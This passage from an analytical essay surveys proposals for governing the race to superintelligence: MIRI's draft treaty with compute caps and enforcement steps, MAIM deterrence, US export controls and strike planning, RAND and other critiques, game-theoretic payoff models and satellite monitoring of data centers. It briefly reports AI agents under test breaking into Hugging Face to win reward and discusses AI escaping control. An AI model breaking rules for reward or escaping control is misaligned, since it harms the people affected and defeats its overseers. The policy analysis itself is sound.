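Seven months later, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published a treaty text that tries to settle it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The MIRI text adds fifteen articles on chips, research, inspection and enforcement. The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, and other states would join later. A technical body under the council would do the monitoring.

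The caps are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a computation. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ already used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

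Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the main cap in mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Members would also have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility. A large data center could stay where it was and remain privately owned, with monitoring on site. Chip factories would be monitored too, and members would not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

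The 16-chip limit follows from the caps. Scher and colleagues calculate that a 16-chip cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a small run without permission, but a forbidden one would be very slow.

Better algorithms would invalidate this calculation. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for four years, a result that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², or nine days on 16 chips. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. It describes this restriction as undesirable but necessary, because otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments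 to keep track of many of them. But it acknowledges that a few people working on a different approach to AI, with ordinary hardware, would be much harder to find.

Members suspected of cheating would face short-notice inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. The response to a suspected violation goes through several steps:

1. A member that suspects another asks for an explanation. The other has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it.
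2. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council examines the case and may approve an inspection.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force.
4. Members can restrict trade and assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a member can sabotage the project by cyber means, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military action.

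In an emergency, a member could go straight to the fifth step and attack, but only if it had credible evidence and the attack was necessary and proportionate. As soon as security allowed, it would have to publish what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

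The steps work less well in a dispute between the two founders, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services. It also lets a single member use force before the council has ruled, with a review afterward, but the member that attacked could block an unfavorable review too. In such a dispute, the middle steps depend on the suspect's cooperation, and without it each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services and weapons, much as under MAIM.

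### How a ban differs from MAIM

MAIM limits a state's AI projects only to the extent that rivals can find and sabotage them. The draft agreement would instead have the United States and China stop their own largest training runs and open their data centers to each other before enforcing the limit on anyone else. A state that abandons its project under MAIM may worry that the rival who threatened it will continue in secret and win. It would have much less reason to worry under a verified ban, because the enforcers would have stopped too. Abecassis and his colleagues present the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent shared danger.

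The limit is also a number announced in advance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to publish their escalation ladders, so both proposals depend on advance warning. But recursion has no agreed measure. The draft treats unauthorized training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Governments would not have to argue about motives, but they would sometimes punish a project that was no danger to anyone.

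Force against a member could be justified by its breach of rules it had accepted, but that justification doesn't apply to a state that never signed. Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance threatening to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, but critics replied that no treaty had authorized that raid. The draft appeals instead to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and building a data center isn't one. Most such strikes would be preventive, because the draft's caps are well below the level at which its authors expect AI to become dangerous.

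A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons program. They suggest that states could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

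Scher and colleagues intend a halt that could last for decades, until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe to build. Their agreement would let members keep their AI chips, which makes the halt easier to break. A country that expelled the inspectors would already have the machines it needed, and others might have little time to react. If members instead destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker version because it keeps today's AI services running, which they hope will make the agreement easier to accept.

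### Who would sign, and who would enforce it

One objection is that the major powers will not agree to such a ban. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. They also admit that the agreement would end the United States' lead, forgo real benefits and expose secrets to foreign inspectors. But they think the leaders of both countries would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction far exceeds the risks governments tolerate elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft adds that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss or a surge of public support.

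This reply explains what leaders would do once convinced, but not how they would become convinced or why this would happen in both countries at about the same time. The timing matters because partial bans gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban on others, the next competitor would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years.

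MIRI therefore suggests starting with steps that ask less of governments. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs before negotiating limits. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, is milder and calls for tools to slow development rather than a ban. The drawback of the gradual route is that chips keep spreading and algorithms keep improving while governments build trust.

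A second objection is that the powers might sign the agreement but probably would not attack a nuclear-armed state to enforce it. Yudkowsky responds with the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have the United States and China tell it that they were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its leaders would not expect to survive one. Even if they threatened one, he would want the agreement enforced. He wants all of this stated bluntly in advance, because wars have started when one government misread another's warning.

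The threat would be believable only if the leaders making it really were that frightened. But leaders who shared that fear would seldom need to be threatened. The hard case is a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated and the benefits are real. If that government is a small nuclear power, the ban has a clear advantage over MAIM, because both superpowers would make the threat together and neither would be trying to get ahead of the other.

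That advantage disappears if the violator is China or the United States. An agreed limit would make the breach easier to recognize and give other countries a reason to side with the enforcer. But the enforcer would still have to decide whether to attack data centers in a country that could destroy it, and the risk of retaliation would be no smaller than under MAIM.

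## The case for holding a rival back and preparing to intervene

MAIM and the draft ban would both require the leading country to limit its own AI projects. Some writers, most of them American, would instead let the leader continue. They want the United States to withhold the technology China needs to catch up, and to prepare harsher measures in case China is about to reach AGI first anyway.

Measures can be weaker under this policy than under a ban, because delaying the rival can be enough. Suppose the United States is two years from AGI and China is three. If a breakthrough cuts China's remaining time to 18 months, sabotage that delays China by a year would put the United States ahead again, by six months. The Chinese project would survive, which would be a failure under a ban, but under this policy that matters only if six months is too short for the United States to do anything lasting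 with its lead.

### Why start with denial

Most governments accept export controls as lawful, and the United States has restricted chip sales to China for years. The rules and enforcement offices already exist, so tightening the controls requires neither a treaty nor a new weapon.

Unlike a missile strike, an export control can also be reversed, so a government can loosen it in exchange for something it wants. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In work collected in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's research on China, Janet Egan and James Sanders objected that such sales threaten a key American advantage. Denial is vulnerable to such deals because a president can relax the controls for reasons unrelated to AGI, and chips already delivered stay in China.

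The effect of denial can grow with time. Egan and Michelle Nie, in the same digest, want to restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Restricting equipment limits China's production for years, beyond the immediate effect of refusing to sell it chips. If a set of machines would make 100,000 AI chips a year, China would be 100,000 chips short after one year without them and 500,000 short after five, unless it found a substitute. China is investing in a substitute, and a July 2025 CNAS report adds that smuggled chips have already eroded the American lead.

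American export controls achieve less if other countries sell what the United States won't. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, wants democracies to build partnerships that would let them dominate AI together, from natural resources to finished services. That would make the controls harder to evade, but it would also give China more reason to think a whole bloc meant to keep it behind.

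The argument for preparing to intervene starts from the possibility that denial fails. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. If the company were Chinese, the president might have to choose quickly among options that nobody had studied. Officials who had never worked out what a cyberattack could achieve might overestimate its effect, or resort to missile strikes too soon.

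Governments can cheaply test decisions about intervening by running exercises like RAND's, in which participants advise the president. Officials in an exercise on stopping a Chinese project might conclude that a strike would fail, so someone who opposes strikes could support holding the exercise.

### What Stokes recommends

Stokes's CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI*, combines denial and preparation. It divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases, describes five mechanisms by which AGI could increase or reduce either country's power, and makes nine recommendations to the US government.

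The proposals on denial, tracking, intervention and theft form a single plan. Washington would track the inputs to AGI, and thresholds that might show it was close, to learn whether denial was working and when to consider stronger action. The scenario exercise would prepare officials for that decision. If China developed AGI first, the fallback would be to steal or reverse-engineer it.

Stokes wants the United States to prepare even though it is ahead, because a Chinese company might make a "surprise technological breakthrough". He points to Chinese progress in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. Such a breakthrough would also be hard to detect with his tracking system. If it were a new method that needed far fewer chips, the count of chips and power stations would barely change.

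At an online event about the report, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin by working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. They would also have to decide which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and judge the risk of a general war. Starting with the evidence makes sense because the hardest judgment would be whether China was really about to succeed.

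Stokes considers strikes both before and after China has AGI, and timing makes that decision harder. A strike beforehand has the best chance of keeping China from getting AGI, but that is also when the uncertainty is greatest. The evidence would be better afterward, but China could already have copied the model weights.

Stealing the technology would avoid that problem, because a thief can wait until there is something to steal. Stokes thinks the United States would be legally and morally justified, given China's alleged record of taking American intellectual property. He also warns that it has been decades since American intelligence was organized to collect technological secrets, so it would have to start preparing early. Beijing could use the same argument to justify stealing American weights. A stolen copy would give the United States its own system, which helps if the danger is Chinese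 dominance but not if the danger is that nobody can control the system.

### Sabotage and bombing in the report

Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could, in the words Wilkins quotes, "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the wording fits China equally well, and China is behind today.

Stokes also writes that conventional weapons can destroy data centers, but he recommends the exercise, not a strike.

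Many readers saw a stronger version in headlines such as TechRadar's. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) includes an AI-written summary, which describes the strikes as a recommendation that critics widely condemn as reckless but notes that no incident has occurred.

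The headlines misreported the recommendation, but by less than Stokes's defenders may think. A government that has chosen possible targets and matched weapons to them can attack sooner than one that has not. China could not easily tell whether such work was a study or a plan, and it would have good reason to assume it was a plan.

### The response from Beijing and from critics at home

The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded in a September 2026 editorial that called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said China would not let "this fantasy" succeed. The editorial also argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat.

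The editorial presents Stokes's ideas as close to official policy, on the evidence that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, helped found CNAS and that Stokes once worked in the White House. The worry is reasonable, since people move between Washington think tanks and government, but CNAS takes no institutional positions and its reports give only their authors' views. The editorial also treats Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had sought policy influence from the start. But he was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, whose workings an earlier generation of officials had to learn before they could make policy.

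The *Global Times* is a party newspaper and doesn't speak for the Chinese government as a foreign ministry does, but its editorial shows how the two halves of the policy can look from China. American writers usually defend export controls as a peaceful alternative to force. The editorial describes the "technology containment of China" as having slipped from a contest over rules into fantasies of force, which makes export controls and military strikes part of the same campaign. If officials in Beijing agree, preparing for strikes makes even the peaceful measures look more threatening.

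Stokes has American critics too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries. He thought it especially reckless to attack data centers because of how China might or might not use them in the future. Dir.bg criticizes Stokes for not working through how China would probably respond to a bombing. Stokes acknowledges the danger of escalation, but an exercise that left out China's response would be little help to officials deciding whether to strike.

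### Why the rival might attack first

A country that races toward AGI while holding its rival back gives the rival a reason to attack it. China could respond to American efforts to hold it back by trying to catch up, accepting second place or sabotaging the leader. Tighter controls make catching up harder. If Chinese leaders also fear that second place means permanent subordination, sabotage may be the least bad option left, and it would be most attractive just before the United States succeeded. *TechRadar* asks whether self-preservation would then justify China bombing American data centers. Delaney's estimate of whether China would sabotage an American project starts from the same fear.

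Denial has ended in war before. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's main supply of oil, and Japan's leaders decided to attack before their reserves ran out. The comparison is imperfect because Japan needed oil for a war it was already fighting, while China can run its economy and armed forces without the best American AI chips. Years of chip controls have not led China to attack the United States, but we can infer little from that about how it would behave if it thought AGI was months away and would settle the contest for good. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as the technology comes closer.

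Supporters of one-sided denial reply that it matters which of the two countries leads. A CNAS report from June 2026 argues that the gravest risks of Chinese AI come from the political system behind it, which tolerates no independent centers of power and uses AI as a tool of the state. Anthropic adds that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The Carnegie Endowment also sees a safety problem, because authoritarian governments tend to hide their failures, which makes accidents more likely if they lead the race.

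These are serious reasons to prefer that a democracy lead, but they do not answer the objection, which is about what Beijing would do. Chinese leaders can act on their own fears without accepting an American judgment of their political system. The reply would be stronger if the United States could reassure China about how it would use its lead. Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler have urged Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI, and suggest measures to prevent accidents and stabilize the relationship. Such an agreement could lower the chance of an accidental clash, but it would not stop the race to AGI, so China would still have its main reason to attack deliberately.

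This policy also assumes that China is racing to build AGI, which is uncertain. Participants in panels held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race to AGI. They said American companies often emphasize breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy focuses more on spreading AI through existing industries. If that is right, chip controls still slow China down, but open preparation for strikes could persuade its leaders that AGI matters more than they had thought.

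Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and argue that it is dangerous in itself to expect the first country to build AGI to gain an overwhelming, lasting advantage. They would rather make the United States resilient enough to cope with a rival's progress. A CNAS commentary from December 2025 likewise recommends humility, since no one knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

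Their doubts apply to both countries, because the American case for attacking a Chinese project at the last moment and the Chinese case for attacking an American one both depend on the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. Washington cannot promote that belief at home to justify preparing for strikes and expect Beijing to ignore it.

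## The case against attacking AI projects

Some researchers would accept milder measures against a rival AI project but oppose sabotage and military strikes. They agree that a rival's AGI could be dangerous, but they expect attacks on AI projects to fail and think a standing threat to attack would make war more likely. Others argue only that deterrence by sabotage would fail.

### A weak threat that could still start a war

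Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, published a commentary criticizing MAIM within weeks of its proposal. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their objections and proposes his own alternative.

Critics doubt that either superpower could carry out a threat to attack the other's AI projects. Each has hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to hit far fewer to spoil a single training run. But to keep a country from building AGI, it would also have to hit the places where the work could continue.

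They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Abecassis makes a similar point about red lines. According to the RAND commentary, years of such uncertainty would make each country study the other's AI work with an intensity close to paranoia, and a misreading could lead to an attack. The commentary calls this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

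The threat might even speed up the race. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use the system to prevent the attack, so a project close to success would have reason to hurry. In the nuclear formula applied earlier to MAIM, a shorter final stage raises *π*, the chance that the project escapes sabotage. MAIM would then speed up projects that expect to escape sabotage, while slowing those that expect their rivals to catch them.

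Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence prevented open war during the Cold War because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy.

These objections reflect Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will emerge from many small steps and arrive unevenly across fields. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for intelligence alone to produce quick gains, and that even a brilliant discovery has to be tested and manufactured. If he is right, no single moment would give one country absolute dominance. He concedes that leaders act on what they believe, and that he would reach a different conclusion if there were a single profound threshold.

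He expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. The break-in did harm but gave no country an advantage over another, and a foreign strike on OpenAI's data centers would have been far out of proportion to it.

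### Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about each premise

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney ask only whether states will behave as MAIM predicts. They break the prediction into four premises, three of which are close to those in Delaney's later estimate, and give reasons to doubt each one.

The first premise is that superintelligence leads to world domination. This requires a large gap between the leading country and the rest, and the article found little sign of one in the steady progress from 2022 to 2025. China could also narrow a gap by stealing the model weights. A reader defending MAIM in a comment under the article agrees that the gap is what matters, but counts stealing weights as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap. That stretches the term a long way, since the leader's project would continue and, if the system were uncontrollable,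 two countries would then have it.

The second premise is that China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it. Chinese leaders would need to be very confident that domination was coming and willing to fight. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat AI training as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start seeing the largest training runs as acts of war.

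China would also have to consider how the United States might respond. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review contains the kind of vague nuclear threat against cyberattackers that Hendrycks and Khoja cite in MAIM's favor. But if that threat deters attacks on the American power grid, it should also deter the attacks on American data centers that MAIM depends on.

The third premise is that the United States would slow down rather than fight. Wildeford and Delaney think it might instead harden its data centers and threaten retaliation, which Delaney also describes as an option for a government that prefers to race. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Domestic politics could discourage a president from negotiating under threat, since that might look like giving in to blackmail, but public fear of war might also force a settlement that the president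 should have refused.

The last premise is that all this leads to a stable peace. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find none of them clearly present for AI. They share some of Abecassis's doubts, such as the lack of a clear red line, but others concern AI itself. An AI-run attack could imitate another country's methods, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. An advanced AI system might also escape control while both governments were respecting the standoff, unlike a nuclear warhead, which does nothing until somebody launches it. And deterrence works only if both sides know they are in it, which was not true of MAIM when Wildeford and Delaney wrote.

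The prediction fails if any of the four premises fails. Wildeford and Delaney don't oppose all coercion, however. They support keeping dangerous AI from spreading, and they leave open whether the United States should help build a MAIM regime, for example by agreeing on verification with China or deliberately leaving its own AI projects vulnerable.

### When leaders might attack anyway

A government might attack a rival AI project even if doing so is a bad idea. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what would tempt a government to launch such an attack. The variables below come from *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter issue in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes a later version of the study at length.

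| Variable | What would raise the risk of attack | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI quickly brings explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the first country keeps its lead | AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, so others have time to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | AGI depends on a few huge data centers | The work is spread over many protected sites that can replace one another |
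| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Leaders expect escalation, perhaps to nuclear war |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | Leaders think a stronger rival would destroy them or make intolerable demands | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

In this framework, the risk of war depends as much on leaders' beliefs as on the facts. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to transform the balance of power quickly and permanently, think a stronger enemy would destroy them, and think force can prevent this without a general war. Few leaders are likely to hold all of these beliefs at once, and Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

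A person could accept both this estimate and Delaney's 60% chance that China would attack if it expected disempowerment. Delaney's figure includes cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, and it applies only if China already holds that belief, which is the most dangerous one.

They also find that preventive war is relatively more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. The more likely attacker is a country that already has AGI and wants to keep it from everyone else, whereas in the usual account of MAIM, the country that is behind attacks the leader. A country with AGI would know what the technology could do and might expect it to help them win, while a country that was behind would have to guess at its capabilities.

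Clark thinks the study poses a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI, because persuading leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful also gives them a motive to attack. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against a system that escapes control.

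The study suggests making attacks harder by running AI work in dispersed, hardened data centers with spare capacity. A leader who fears AGI would then gain less from bombing any one of them. This approach doesn't depend on keeping anyone ignorant, which could not last long if AI kept improving.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again rather than let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government would be most tempted if its rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A race could turn a crisis there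 into a war even if neither side had planned to attack an AI project.

### Preparing to live with a rival's AGI

A country that neither attacks its rival's project nor trusts its rival can try to make itself hard to defeat. In Frelinger and Mueller's version of this strategy, AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack could not easily interrupt American progress, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. They drew inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They intend Rideout to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep future leaders' options open, and they say explicitly that it is not a strategy for winning the race or slowing it.

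Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. But most of the effort would go into resilience, such as dispersing data centers, improving cybersecurity and training the public to cope with disruption. The United States would also preserve enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with it.

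Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Some of the other measures could undermine the promise. Intelligence on a project's location and progress is also what an attacker would need, and each government would have to take the other's word that it was collecting the information only to reassure itself.

The advice to harden data centers contradicts MAIM, whose supporters want them to stay vulnerable. Each side may be right about a different kind of rival. If Chinese leaders think they can cope with an American AGI, a hardened data center isn't worth attacking. If they think an American AGI would end their state, hardening could provoke the early attack that MAIM's supporters warn of. Resilience in the rest of society therefore matters, because a country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack in desperation.

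Both strategies would reduce what a country loses when a rival's project succeeds, but neither would stop or even delay the project. They are best suited to cases where the lead is large but not overwhelming.

### From the dangers of racing to cooperation

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also show why it would defeat its own purpose. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, rivals would have a reason to start a war to stop it from being built. A race would also make people more likely to lose control of the system, and an American monopoly could be used to end democracy in the United States. They treat the prospect of attack chiefly as a reason not to race. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides do best by holding back but each needs to believe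 that the other will too.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out a similar argument as a game. The version that favors racing is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff when both countries race, from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not.

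That alone doesn't make restraint the better choice. If its rival races, a country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so with these payoffs even a small chance that the rival races favors racing. The case for restraint therefore also depends on the paper's claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

The payoffs determine how large this effect has to be. Let *r* be the chance that the rival races if the first country does, and *h* the chance that it races if the first country holds back. On average, racing is worth 3 − 2*r* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*h*, so holding back is better if *h* is less than two-thirds of *r*. For example, if the rival would match a race with 90% probability, restraint has to lower the chance that it races to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the two-thirds figure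 is illustrative. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would make the condition easier to meet.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss deterrence as one way to make a rival less likely to race. They think it could slow the most advanced projects for a while but probably not halt AI permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed huge data centers. They worry that a government might attack the wrong site because it misjudged what its rival was doing there. Countries in a standoff might also build AI to police and outmaneuver each other, which they say could encourage the power-seeking behavior that makes AI hard to control. Still, they don't reject deterrence, and they say they cannot tell whether it carries a greater risk of nuclear escalation than a race does.

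They prefer enforceable agreements, from shared safety tests to a joint decision not to build AGI. They write that enforcement would have to be very strong, but in their 2025 paper they found few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds in a formal model that accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

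Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three dangers of a race: a country that races may lose, it may provoke a war, and it may help to create AI that nobody controls. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but the third means that a country could beat its rival and still lose everything to its own AI.

They fear that American talk of a race could make China start one. They want the United States to improve AI safety on its own and with other countries. Restrictions on superintelligence would need close monitoring and might not last, so they suggest that steering AI toward forms that help defenders may be more practical. Joint safety research might also succeed where broader agreements fail.

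### If a rival is about to succeed

Supporters of attack can accept most of these arguments and still ask what a government should do if restraint fails. Suppose a rival is weeks away from a system that will give it permanent dominance, or one that it cannot control. Sanctions would be too slow. Rideout might limit the damage from dominance if the rival's lead turned out to be survivable. It may offer no protection against an uncontrolled superintelligence, because hardened data centers and trained citizens would be little use against a system that could outthink everyone defending them.

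Some writers who warn against racing allow for this emergency. Rendall and colleagues write that if a superintelligence were determined to thwart people, they could stop it only before it became superintelligent. *Against racing to AGI* says deterrence would be especially worth considering if there were substantial evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that an adversary was close to dominance. Neither recommends a strike, but both weaken the case for ruling one out in every circumstance.

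Mazarr's promise not to attack would not physically prevent a strike either, because a government that thought its survival was at stake could break it. The United States and China would still have their missiles and military hackers, but they would give up the standing threat of attack and perhaps the advance planning that Mitre and Stokes recommend.

A simple calculation shows what divides the two sides. Let *p* be the chance that the project really would cause the catastrophe, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *w* the chance that the attack would start a major war. If the catastrophe would cost *C* and the war *W*, attacking is better than waiting only if

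*p* × *s* × *C* > *w* × *W*

Suppose an attack has a one-in-four chance of preventing the catastrophe and a one-in-ten chance of starting a war. If the government is 20% sure that the danger is real, the catastrophe has to be more than twice as bad as the war to justify attacking. If it is only 2% sure, the catastrophe has to be more than twenty times as bad. People who think the catastrophe would be human extinction may support an attack even at 2%, while those who think it would be a powerful but survivable rival will probably oppose one even at 20%.

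Opponents of attack think *p* will be hard to establish and *s* will be low. They add that the formula leaves out a risk, since a threat maintained for years can start a war by mistake even if the emergency never comes. If an attack only delays the project, *s* has to include the chance that somebody uses the extra time to remove the danger, perhaps by reaching an agreement. A country whose data centers have just been destroyed may be less willing to agree to one.

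## Whether a rival's project can be seen

A government that wants to deter, limit or attack a rival's AI project needs to know where the rival's compute is, what the rival is using it for, and how capable the resulting model is. It can often locate the compute from outside the rival's territory. Finding out what the compute is used for usually requires access to the data center, and finding out how capable the model is requires access to the model or to people who work on it.

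| Means of monitoring | Where is the compute? | What is it doing? | How capable is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Can show that a site is running, but not what it runs | No |
| Electricity records | Good for large loads, if the utility shares them | No | No |
| Chip sales and registries | Often show who owns a chip, less often where it is | No | No |
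| Inspection | Good for sites that inspectors can enter | Partly, with access to the machines | Only if inspectors may test the model |
| Records of computation | Cover declared chips only | Good, if the owner cannot falsify them | Only indirectly |
| Espionage | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, even before release |

Anyone can test a model once its developer releases it, but a government hoping to surprise its rivals would keep its best model secret.

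### Finding large data centers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures AI data centers for a public database. Its analysts start from news, company statements and permits. They then search satellite images for features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse: cooling units on or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

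The cooling equipment also lets them estimate a site's power. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. Some images also show whether a building is in use. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, an annotated view of a site in Virginia, streaks of color on the cooling fans show that the fans were turning.

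The database covers 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The rest may also be visible, because the group concentrates on the largest new sites and started with the United States. Intelligence agencies also have sources that a research group lacks. But much of the detail comes from permits, which American local governments often publish online, so China can probably watch the United States more easily than the United States can watch China.

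About 80% of the group's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

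Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI now lists the New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts and Abilene at 824, far more than the Maryland and Sandia researchers estimated, probably because more buildings have come into service.

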